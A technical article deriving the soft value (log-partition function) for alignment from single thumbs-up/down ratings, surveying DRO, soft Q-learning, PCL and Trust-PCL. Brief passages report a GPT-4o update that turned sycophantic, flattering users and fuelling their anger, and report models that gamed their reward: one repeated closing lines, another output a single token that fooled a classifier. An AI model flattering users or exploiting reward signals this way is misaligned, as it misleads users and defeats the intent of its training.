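# Learning the log-partition function as a value baseline for alignment from single rated responses

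## Single ratings and the prompt-dependent normalizer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Usually a rater compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Some methods use single ratings instead, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user leaves under one answer in a chat window. The mathematics is nearly identical, but with single ratings the equation keeps a term that cancels when two answers are compared. This term, called the log-partition function or soft value, is one number per request. Nobody can calculate it exactly for most rewards, so several methods train a second neural network to predict it.

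### Where single ratings come from

Each record of single-response data contains a prompt x, one response y and a scalar rating r. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced direct reward optimization (DRO), a method for such data, in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. They code a thumbs-up as r = 1 and assume that some policy, often unknown, produced the responses. In this literature, a policy is a model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

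They argue for such data mostly on cost. Comparisons generally come from paid raters, whereas users rate single answers while using a product, and user logs mostly contain one response per prompt. Comparing also gets harder as models improve, because both responses are strong. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), whose method *KTO* learns from desirable/undesirable labels, likewise call binary feedback more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences.

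*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, but the team still built a training set of 1 million labelled examples, oversampling responses with hearts to a tenth of the total. They labelled responses without a heart 0. Such data is abundant, but each example carries little information, because most of the negative labels record only that a user did nothing.

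OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that, among other changes, added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI therefore did not blame the ratings alone, although its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. Thumbs ratings are also among the measures OpenAI uses in small A/B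 tests before a launch, and users in those tests had seemed to like the model.

OpenAI describes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes fresh responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nothing in its account suggests that it used DRO. Meta's team also had its model write fresh responses. A classifier scored how likely each response was to receive a heart, and separate rewards covered helpfulness and safety. Hearts rose by 28% in the most aggressive variant. Over-optimisation also produced models that repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". DRO and its relatives train on the logged records instead of fresh responses, and in that setting the normalizer becomes a practical problem.

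### The objective and its solution

Nearly all of this work starts from one objective. For a prompt x, find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The temperature τ sets the price of moving away from the reference. (Most authors on language models write β for it.)

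The maximum has a closed form, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, derives it by adding and subtracting a single term. Define the partition function

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses, and use it to define a policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes these probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms shows that r − τ log(π/π_ref) equals τ log Z(x) − τ log(π/π*) for every response. The average of the left side under π is J(π), so

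J(π) = τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier, setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. In that derivation, Z(x) is only the constant that makes them sum to one.

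Now write V*(x) = τ log Z(x). This is the soft value, the log-partition function in units of reward. Taking the logarithm of π* and rearranging gives the equation on which single-response methods rest:

r(x,y) − V*(x) = τ log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

On the left is the rating measured from a prompt-specific zero point. On the right is the amount by which the optimal policy raises or lowers the log-probability of that response, times τ. With two responses to the same prompt, subtraction removes the zero point:

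r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = τ log [π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − τ log [π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

With one response it stays:

r(x,y₁) = τ log [π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + V*(x).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for learning from comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on that subtraction. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y₁ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. As Lambert shows, the factor containing Z(x) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Richemond and colleagues make the same comparison in an appendix and conclude that the single-response setting needs an explicit V. The appendix's first equation gives V the wrong sign, but the sign is correct in the main text. DRO trains a network for V alongside the policy, while KTO uses a single reference point for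 all prompts.

Computing Z(x) by direct summation is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), there are more than 10^447 possible responses of 100 tokens, and almost none of them has a rating. The difficulty remains even when the reward can be computed for any response. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the model's own log-probability as the reward, and exact sampling from the resulting optimal policy is still intractable at scale.

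### What the soft value measures

Setting π = π* in the last expression for J gives J(π*) = V*(x). The soft value is thus the highest score any policy can reach on the prompt, where a policy's score is its average rating minus the penalty for diverging from the reference. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

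The reference policy has zero penalty, so its score is its mean reward, and V* is at least that mean. V* is at most the maximum reward, because no policy can average more than that and the penalty can only lower its score.

The temperature τ determines where the soft value V* falls between the mean reward and the maximum reward. Let λ = 1/τ and let A(λ) be the logarithm of the average of exp(λr) under the reference policy, so that V* = A(λ)/λ. Dymetman's results give A(0) = 0 and a slope at zero equal to the reference policy's mean reward. As τ grows, λ goes to zero and A(λ)/λ goes to that slope, so V* tends to the mean. For small τ, we can use the fact that Z(x) is at least as large as the best response's term. V* is therefore no lower than the maximum reward plus τ times the log-probability of the best response under the reference policy. That correction vanishes as τ shrinks, so V* tends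 to the maximum. Because A is convex and A(0) = 0, raising τ never raises V*. When the reference policy is uniform, V* is, up to a constant, the log-sum-exp of the rewards, which is called "soft" because it is a smooth approximation of their maximum.

V* stays fixed throughout training because Z(x) is an average over responses from the frozen reference. In most reinforcement learning, the value function is instead the average reward of the current policy, so it shifts whenever the policy does. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress this contrast in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* and call r − V* the optimal advantage.

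For a 0/1 rating the soft value depends on the prompt through a single number. Suppose that a fraction p of the reference policy's responses to the prompt would earn approval, and that a given response always earns the same rating. The average of exp(r/τ) then mixes exp(1/τ) with weight p and 1 with weight 1 − p, so

V*(x) = τ log(1 − p + p exp(1/τ)).

Three prompts at τ = 1 show how much this matters. The last column gives the share of approved responses under the optimal policy.

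| Approval rate p under the reference | V* | Thumbs-up counts | Thumbs-down counts | Approval rate under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.159 | +0.841 | −0.159 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | +0.380 | −0.620 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 0.935 | +0.065 | −0.935 | 0.961 |

On the hard prompt, the reference model earns approval one time in ten, so a thumbs-up is unexpected. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of an approved response by exp(0.841), about 2.3, and lowers the probability of a rejected response by only 15%. On the easy prompt, it raises the probability of an approved response by about 7% and cuts the probability of a rejected response to 39% of what it was. At τ = 0.1 the soft value of the hard prompt would be 0.770, most of the way to the maximum of 1. At τ = 10 it would be 0.105, barely above the approval rate.

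The gap between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down is exactly 1 in every row. A comparison between a good and a bad response to the same prompt depends only on that gap, so a method based on comparisons can ignore how easy the prompt was. With single ratings, V* determines how the gap divides into a push up and a push down. Omitting V* and treating the raw rating as τ times the log-ratio would multiply the probability of every approved response by e ≈ 2.72 and leave the rest unchanged. The probabilities on the easy prompt would then sum to 2.55, the value of Z(x) there.

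### Generous and stingy prompts

Ratings differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations involving emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations or personal writing, and that users often give them to end a conversation warmly. A method that took each rating at face value would treat part of this variation as evidence about the responses.

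If every rating for prompt x rises by b(x), each term of Z(x) is multiplied by exp(b(x)/τ), so V*(x) also rises by b(x), and r − V* and π* do not change. Ethayarajh and colleagues likewise point out that the reward implied by the optimal policy is the true reward minus τ log Z(x), and that rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent term lead to the same optimal policy. If raters score the hard prompt of the table as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, V* becomes 1.159, and r − V* is still −0.159 and +0.841 for the two ratings. A correct V therefore corrects for differences in how generously people rate different prompts, which a single constant for the whole dataset cannot do.

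The result is exact only for shifts in the ratings. Doubling every rating, for example, has the same effect on π* as halving τ. With thumbs, generosity is seldom a pure shift, because a lenient user cannot give a rating of 1.3 and instead approves some responses that a stricter user would reject. If lenience raises the middle prompt's approval rate from 0.5 to 0.9, V* rises from 0.620 to 0.935, so each thumbs-up counts for less, as it should. But after subtracting V*, the responses approved only because of lenience get the same +0.065 as those a stricter user would also approve, and no number that depends only on the prompt can separate the two groups.

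The same is true of any bias for or against a kind of response. Meta's classifier sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores because users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even when it is right. If ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers over candid ones, the extra approval depends on the response, so subtracting V* doesn't remove it, however accurately a network has learned V*.

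## Soft Q-learning and path consistency learning

The idea of training a network to predict the soft value comes from reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots, where an agent makes many decisions in a row and each decision has its own normalizer. In 2017 several groups worked out how these normalizers are related. For a language model that writes one token at a time, their equations reduce to the equation for V*(x) derived above.

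### Replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp

At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and arrives in a new state s'. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. When total reward is the only goal, the value of a state is

V(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γV(s')].

Q-learning trains a network Q(s,a) to predict the quantity in brackets. The training target is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value the network currently predicts for any action in the next state.

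Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness. At every step the agent also earns τ times the entropy of its policy, which is the average of −log π(a|s). The best policy then spreads its probability over several actions, and a log-sum-exp takes the place of the maximum:

V*(s) = τ log Σ_a exp([r(s,a) + γV*(s')] / τ).

The hard maximum returns as τ goes to zero. If we write Q*(s,a) for r(s,a) + γV*(s'), the optimal policy is

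π*(a|s) = exp([Q*(s,a) − V*(s)] / τ),

so exp(V*(s)/τ) is the number that makes the action probabilities sum to one. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, introduced an algorithm of this kind under the name soft Q-learning and identified V*/τ as the log-partition function. They credit earlier work with the objective, including a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their own interest was in robots that learn many ways of doing a task instead of one. Because a robot's actions are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which they estimate by sampling actions and reweighting them.

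An entropy bonus and a KL penalty differ only by a constant when the reference policy is uniform. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the entropy version gives V* = log(e + 1) = 1.313, which is above the best reward because the policy also earns a bonus for randomness. A KL penalty towards a uniform reference subtracts log 2 and gives 0.620, the soft value of the middle prompt in the table above. The constant can still matter when episodes vary in length. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, tried both versions on Atari games. The entropy version seemed slightly better than ordinary Q-learning and the KL version was worse, possibly because the entropy version adds a positive constant at every step, which rewards longer episodes. This is weak evidence, with only two runs per game, but the same mechanism would apply to text,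 where a bonus per token favours longer answers.

### The link to policy gradients

The main result of Schulman and colleagues concerns the KL version, and its one-step case is almost exactly the single-response problem. They write the predicted reward of an action as

q(a) = v + τ log [π(a)/π_ref(a)],

where v is the soft value that q implies, and train it with the squared loss ½(q(a) − r)². Differentiating gives two terms, one from the log-ratio and one from v. If the actions come from the current policy, the first term is −τ times the gradient of the regularised objective J(π), so descending the loss improves the policy just as a policy-gradient method would. The second term moves v towards J(π). *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) reaches the same equivalence from the fact that V* is the best score any policy can attain.

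The baseline v drops out of the policy's gradient because the average of ∇log π under π is zero. With logged ratings, the average is taken under some other distribution and need not be zero, so the equivalence doesn't carry over.

It also fixes how strongly the loss trains v relative to the policy. The policy gradient has a factor of τ that the value gradient lacks, so the loss weights the value error by 1/τ relative to the policy term. At τ = 0.01 that weight is 100, whereas Schulman and colleagues had found that 0.5 worked well in an ordinary actor-critic method (one that trains a policy alongside a network predicting its returns). A weight of 100 made learning unstable in both methods, so they rescaled the gradients.

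### An equation that holds on every path

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use actions from any source. They start from the formula for π* under the entropy bonus and take its logarithm. When each action leads to a definite next state, the result is

V*(s) − γV*(s') = r(s,a) − τ log π*(a|s).

This equation holds for each action separately, without averaging over the policy's actions. In the two-action example, the optimal probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, so the better action gives 1 − log 0.731 = 1.313 and the worse one gives 0 − log 0.269 = 1.313. The worse action has a lower reward, but its lower probability under π* makes −log π* larger by the same amount.

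The equation extends to sequences. Take any series of actions from state s₁ to state s_t, multiply the equation for step i by γ^(i−1), and add them up. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

V*(s₁) − γ^(t−1) V*(s_t) = Σ_i γ^(i−1) [r(s_i,a_i) − τ log π*(a_i|s_i)],

with i running from 1 to t − 1. A poor action in the middle of the sequence does no harm, because its low probability under π* enters the sum. Ordinary Q-learning has no such correction. Its values assume the best action at every later step, so the rewards that follow a bad action don't tell us what the hard-maximum value should be. Some Q-learning methods use several steps of reward anyway, and Nachum and colleagues call this theoretically unsound even though it sometimes works.

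The converse matters more for training. If some policy π and some function V satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action, then π = π* and V = V*. To see this for a single decision, suppose v = q_a − τ log π_a for every action a. Then π_a = exp((q_a − v)/τ), and only v = τ log Σ_a exp(q_a/τ) makes these probabilities sum to one. Training can therefore find the normalizer without computing the sum, provided that the equation holds for all actions, but nothing enforces it for actions absent from the data.

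### The loss and its updates

Path consistency learning (PCL), the resulting algorithm, trains a policy π_θ and a value network V_φ to make the two sides agree. For a stretch of d steps starting at s_i, the error is

C = −V_φ(s_i) + γ^d V_φ(s_{i+d}) + Σ_j γ^j [r(s_{i+j},a_{i+j}) − τ log π_θ(a_{i+j}|s_{i+j})],

with j running from 0 to d − 1. The loss is the sum of ½C² over all the stretches in the training batch. Gradient descent gives

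Δθ = η_π C Σ_j γ^j ∇_θ log π_θ(a_{i+j}|s_{i+j}),

Δφ = η_v C [∇_φ V_φ(s_i) − γ^d ∇_φ V_φ(s_{i+d})],

where η_π and η_v are learning rates and η_π absorbs the factor τ. When C is positive, the path earned more than V_φ and the current log-probabilities imply. The first update then makes its actions more likely. The second raises the value at the start and lowers it at the end. Separate rates also let the experimenter choose how fast each network learns, instead of accepting the 1/τ weighting of the joint loss.

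These updates look much like those of advantage actor-critic (A2C), and as τ goes to zero, PCL without stored data becomes a slight variation of A2C. A2C's value network must track the current policy, which takes fresh actions from that policy, whereas PCL's value network has V* as its target. Nachum and colleagues therefore conclude that PCL's value network doesn't need to track the current policy.

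That is true at the solution these methods aim for, but less so during training. Until π reaches that solution, r − τ log π varies across actions, so no single V fits them all. The V that minimizes the squared error then depends on the current policy and on how often each action occurs in the data.

In a stochastic environment, the same action can lead to different next states. The equation then holds only on average over those states, so squaring the error of one sampled path gives a biased estimate of the loss. Nachum and colleagues note that Q-learning has the same problem.

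### What the first experiments tested

The PCL team compared PCL with A3C, a version of A2C with parallel workers, and with a deep Q-network that replayed stored experience. They tested the methods on an artificial decision tree of depth 20 with random rewards on its branches, and on small algorithmic tasks. In these tasks, a recurrent network reads characters one at a time and must, for example, copy them, reverse them or add numbers in base three, with a reward for each correct output. The team chose each method's best settings by grid search and averaged results over five runs, or ten for the tree.

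PCL and A3C performed similarly on the easy copying and reversing tasks. PCL did noticeably better on the tree task and on removing duplicates, and the gap was larger on the addition tasks. The Q-network did worse than PCL on every task. Adding only ten expert demonstrations to the stored data, with batches of 400, improved PCL considerably on the hardest tasks. PCL needed no correction for the demonstrations coming from a different policy.

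The result with demonstrations is the closest of these to learning from logged responses. But the agent kept collecting its own episodes throughout, and the team sampled stored episodes with a preference for high rewards. None of these experiments used only a fixed dataset for training.

Nachum and colleagues also tried dropping the separate value network. In Unified PCL, a single network outputs Q(s,a) for every action, and both other quantities follow from it:

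V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ) and π(a|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/τ).

The unified version was slightly worse on simple tasks and as good or better on hard ones. It requires summing over all actions, which is easy for a handful of moves and feasible for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. If an action is a whole response, the sum is Z(x) again, so a separate network for V is needed.

### Trust-PCL and the reference policy

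PCL rewards entropy, whereas alignment penalises distance from a reference model. *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) closes most of that gap. A penalty of τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals an entropy bonus of τ together with an extra reward of τ log π_ref(a|s) for each action. Substituting that extra reward into the PCL equation gives

V*(s) − γV*(s') = r(s,a) − τ log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)].

The paper uses λ for the weight on the relative entropy and also keeps an entropy bonus, although the bonus is zero in many of its best results.

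Its reference policy is a slowly updated average of the agent's own parameters, about 100 training steps behind, and is meant to keep the policy from changing too fast. V* therefore changes during training, unlike the soft value of a language model with a fixed reference.

The experiments compared Trust-PCL with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits each policy update and needs fresh data every time. They covered six control tasks, five of which involved simulated bodies learning to walk, hop or swim. Trust-PCL matched or beat the team's own implementation of TRPO on every task, with average rewards of 7,057 against 4,344 on HalfCheetah and 6,104 against 4,348 on Ant. An outside implementation of TRPO scored higher than Trust-PCL on Walker2d, at 6,029 against 5,027, though the set-ups differed. The plotted averages use only the best four of five runs, which makes the method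 look more reliable than it was.

Loosening the limit on divergence from the reference made training less stable, and the team concluded that plain PCL, which has no such limit, would fail on these tasks. They also replaced the squared error with a Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, and they call this change crucial for stability. Some large errors were unavoidable because their policy was a single Gaussian over actions and could not satisfy the equation on every path. They found that training the value network at least as fast as the policy helped.

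In the same paper, Nachum and colleagues estimate a normalizer from samples to choose the weight on the penalty. They consider a deterministic environment with no discounting and no entropy bonus, where the optimal probability of a whole episode is its reference probability times exp(R/λ), divided by Z. Here R is the episode's total reward and Z is the average of exp(R/λ) under the reference policy, which they estimate from the last 100 episodes. This is practical when every episode begins in roughly the same state, but each of thousands of different prompts would need its own sample.

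### From tokens to one equation per prompt

When this framework is applied to a language model, the state s_t is the prompt x followed by the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token y_t. Appending a token leads to exactly one next state, so transitions are deterministic. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The rating arrives after the last token, y_T, and every earlier reward is zero. Nothing happens after the response ends, so the value of the final state s_{T+1} is zero.

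With the frozen reference model as π_ref, the Trust-PCL equation for each token before the last is

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}) = −τ log [π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)],

and for the last token it is

V*(s_T) − 0 = r(x,y) − τ log [π*(y_T|s_T)/π_ref(y_T|s_T)].

Now add all T equations. On the left, everything cancels except V*(s₁), and s₁ is the bare prompt. On the right, the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities. This leaves

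V*(x) = r(x,y) − τ log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

This V* is the same quantity as before. Before the last token, exp(V*(s)/τ) is the reference model's average of exp(V*(s')/τ) over the next token. Repeating that average from the prompt x to the end of the response shows that exp(V*(x)/τ) equals Z(x).

A two-token response illustrates which terms remain after the summation. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin with token A or token B. Responses that begin with A get a thumbs-up 90% of the time, and those that begin with B get one 10% of the time. At τ = 1, the soft values are 0.93 after A, 0.16 after B and 0.62 for the prompt.

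| Approved response | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with A | +0.31 | +0.07 | +0.38 |
| Begins with B | −0.46 | +0.84 | +0.38 |

Both totals equal 1 − 0.62. The prompt-level equation constrains only that total, so it doesn't identify which token was responsible for the rating. Methods that assign credit to individual tokens in long chains of reasoning keep a value at every token.

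In return, training needs just one value per prompt. The PCL error for a complete response is

C = r(x,y) − τ log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − V_φ(x),

and the derivation never assumed that π_θ wrote y. DRO, the method of Richemond and colleagues, minimises the square of this error on logged ratings, and trajectory-balance training squares an equivalent one. The bias from chance disappears too, even if two users rate the same answer differently. Random ratings add their variance to the expected squared error, but this variance doesn't depend on θ or φ, so it leaves the minimum where it was. In PCL's harder case, the random quantity was the predicted value of the next state, which does depend on φ.

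### An early application to text

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, describe their work as the first to bring these methods to text generation. They use Unified PCL over the vocabulary. A language model outputs a logit for each token and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. They treat the logits as Q-values, so V at each position is the log-sum-exp of the logits and needs no extra network. Their objective has an entropy bonus and no reference model. They combine the one-step loss with a loss that runs from each token to the end of the text, where the reward is given.

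In one experiment, a three-layer transformer was trained to write a sentence that follows logically from a given one. The 50,000 training examples were deliberately poor. Their average probability of being a valid inference was 50%, and more than two fifths were below 20%. The reward combined a classifier's score with two measures of language quality. The table gives test results under beam search, which looks for a high-probability output. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

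| Training method | Valid inferences (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the data | 80.2 | 5.5 |
| GOLD-s, an off-policy gradient method | 79.9 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then policy gradient | 94.1 | 6.3 |
| Soft Q-learning, both losses | 96.2 | 8.4 |
| Soft Q-learning, one-step loss only | 94.8 | 214.4 |

Soft Q-learning scored highest on validity but lost some fluency. The last row is more informative for single-response training because it shows that, without the loss that reaches the final reward directly, the model learned to output a single token that fooled the classifier. The one-step loss has to pass the reward back through a chain of its own value estimates, and the prompt-level equation has no such chain.

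A second task was to write short prompts that steer another language model towards a topic. With prompts of up to 10 tokens, soft Q-learning reached 70.6% topic accuracy, against 65.4% for imitation plus policy gradient. With up to 5 tokens it scored lower, at 60.8% against 64.3%. Guo and colleagues also trained the 5-token version on existing text alone. Its accuracy was 44.5%, which was better than the 32.7% from imitating the same text but well below the 60.8% with fresh samples. The existing text was randomly assembled and noisy, so the gap may be smaller with real responses. The result suggests that a model can still learn much less when the available paths are poor, even if the training equation is valid on every path.

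Their models were tiny by current standards, and most were trained from scratch. On a standard task with clean data, soft Q-learning from scratch scored 41.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, about the same as ordinary imitation at 41.8. A policy gradient from scratch scored zero.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model proved harder, and Guo and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the two training objectives. One plausible source is that pretraining doesn't determine the log-sum-exp of the logits, which soft Q-learning uses as a value, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The prompt-level equation avoids this problem. It depends on the logits only through the probabilities, its log-ratio is zero when training starts from the reference model, and V is a separate output with no meaning left over from pretraining.

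## Direct reward optimization: training a policy and a value network together

Richemond and colleagues use the name direct reward optimization (DRO) for any method that fits the prompt-level equation to single-response data. Their main algorithm, DRO-V, uses a value network. The theory is simple and mostly convincing, but the evidence that the value network helps in practice is much weaker and comes mainly from one set of 2024 experiments on small models.

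### The loss and its unique minimum

Let ρ be the distribution of prompts and μ the data policy. For any policy π and any function V of the prompt, the DRO loss is

L(π,V) = ½ E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − τ log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²],

where x comes from ρ and y from μ(·|x). The optimal policy and the soft value make the error zero for every response, so L(π*,V*) = 0. Since a squared error is never negative, this pair is a minimum. Richemond and colleagues prove that it is the only one if μ and π_ref have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same responses.

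Suppose another pair, π' and V', also has zero loss. Then the error must be zero for every response that μ can produce, which gives

π'(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / exp(V'(x)/τ).

By the support assumption, this holds for every response that π_ref can produce. A language model with an ordinary softmax output can produce any response, because the softmax gives every token nonzero probability. Summing both sides over y gives 1 = Z(x)/exp(V'(x)/τ). Hence V'(x) = τ log Z(x) = V*(x), and substituting this back gives π' = π*.

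The support assumption matters because only the requirement that probabilities sum to one determines V. If μ never produces some responses, the policy can shift probability to or from them without increasing the loss, so a different V can fit equally well. The theorem also concerns exact averages over μ, which a dataset with one response per prompt approximates poorly.

Because of the theorem, training does not have to enforce the relation between V and π. The two networks can take separate gradient steps, and they will satisfy this relation at the minimum of the loss.

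### Noisy ratings

Random ratings, as noted earlier, add variance to the loss without moving its minimum. To see why, let R be the random rating and r̄(x,y) its mean for that prompt and response. For any prediction f that depends only on x and y,

E[(R − f)²] = E[(r̄ − f)²] + E[(R − r̄)²].

The cross term vanishes because R − r̄ averages to zero for each response. In DRO, f is V plus τ times the log-ratio. The last term contains neither V nor the log-ratio, so it doesn't affect the minimizer. The uniqueness theorem therefore holds with r̄ in place of r, and V* becomes the soft value of the mean rating.

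For thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, r̄ is the share of users who would approve the answer. If 70% of users approve, minimising the squared error gives 0.7, but minimising the absolute error gives the median, which is 1. The Huber loss that stabilised Trust-PCL can also miss the mean. Estimating Z(x) by averaging exp(R/τ) over noisy ratings would introduce a different error. At τ = 1, an answer that half its readers approve would contribute (e + 1)/2 = 1.86 on average instead of exp(0.5) = 1.65.

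Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the same squared loss with a transformed reward whose normalizer is known. They justify the loss by arguing that the noise in the target is probably Gaussian. The noise in a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down is far from Gaussian, but the argument from the mean doesn't require Gaussian noise. Noise does affect how much data is needed. A large network trained for several passes over one rating per response can memorise the individual ratings instead of learning their mean.

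### The two gradients

Write ℓ for the log-ratio log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and C = r − V_φ(x) − τℓ for the error on one record. The gradients of ½C² are

∇_φ = −C ∇_φ V_φ(x),

∇_θ = −τC ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x).

These are the path consistency updates for a whole response. Richemond and colleagues split the second into two parts:

∇_θ = −τ {(r − V_φ(x)) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) − (τ/2) ∇_θ ℓ²}.

The first part looks like an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline, and the second pulls the log-ratio towards zero. Both behave differently from their usual versions because the responses come from μ.

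With logged data, the baseline V prevents the policy from imitating whatever the data policy wrote most often, whereas on-policy it would only reduce the variance of the updates. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and users approve both. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, but A makes up 90% of the data. The derivative of log π with respect to A's logit is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so its average over the data is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. Training on the raw rating of 1 would therefore raise A's probability, although A is no better than B. The soft value here is 1, so r − V* is zero and this effect disappears.

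The penalty also changes. The gradient of ½ℓ² would on average equal the gradient of the KL divergence if the responses came from the current policy, but with logged responses it generally doesn't. The squared penalty acts directly only on responses in the data, while the KL divergence covers every response the policy might write. The main constraint on unlogged responses is that all the probabilities must sum to one.

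### One thumbs-up, followed through

Suppose the hard prompt from earlier, with an approval rate of 0.1 and τ = 1, has ten equally likely responses, of which users approve one. Suppose also that the data comes from the reference policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, we give each response its own logit, treat V as a single adjustable number and set both learning rates to 0.1. The policy starts at the reference, and V starts at 0.1, the mean rating.

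The good response receives a thumbs-up. Its log-ratio is still zero, so C = 1 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.9. The value step adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to V. The policy step adds 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.081 to the good response's logit and subtracts 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 from each of the other logits.

| Quantity | Before | After one thumbs-up | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the good response | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.232 |
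| Log-ratio of the good response | 0 | 0.081 | 0.841 |
| Error C for a thumbs-up on it | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Error C for a thumbs-down on another response | −0.100 | −0.181 | 0 |

The update has raised V above V*, and a thumbs-down now counts for nearly twice as much as before. Since nine thumbs-down arrive for each thumbs-up, they soon bring V down again. At the starting point the errors average zero over the ten responses, so at first the policy tends to move but V does not.

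Unlike plain imitation of approved responses, this method also gives the policy a target to stop at. If the log-ratio of the good response rises far enough that C becomes negative, another thumbs-up makes that response less likely.

In a real language model, log π is a sum over tokens, so the same C multiplies the gradient for every token in the response. If the good response had 300 tokens, a log-ratio of 0.841 would average about 0.003 per token, which raises each token's probability by roughly 0.3%. Small changes to individual tokens can therefore add up to large errors in the sum.

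### What the value network learns along the way

For a fixed policy, the V that minimises the loss is the fitted value

V^π(x) = E_μ[r(x,y) − τ log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

During training, the value network is fit to V^π, which changes as the policy changes. At the start, every log-ratio is zero, so V^π is the mean rating under the data policy, 0.1 in the example. At the optimum, the good response has a log-ratio of 0.841 and each of the others has −0.159. Their average is −0.059, so V^π = 0.1 + 0.059 = 0.159, which is V*.

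Between those points the fitted value can lie on either side of V*. Substituting the equation for π* gives

V^π(x) − V*(x) = τ [KL(μ ‖ π) − KL(μ ‖ π*)].

The target is too low when the policy is closer to the data policy than π* is, and too high when the policy is further away. If training lowers the log-probability of every logged response by 1 and moves the lost probability to text outside the data, the fitted value rises by τ even though no rating has changed.

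During training, the value network is therefore closer to the critic in an actor-critic method than one would expect from the equation for V*. Its errors also make the policy worse, and Richemond and colleagues prove a bound on how much.

### From the loss to DRO-V

DRO-V draws a random batch of records, computes both gradients and updates both networks. Three choices go beyond the loss itself.

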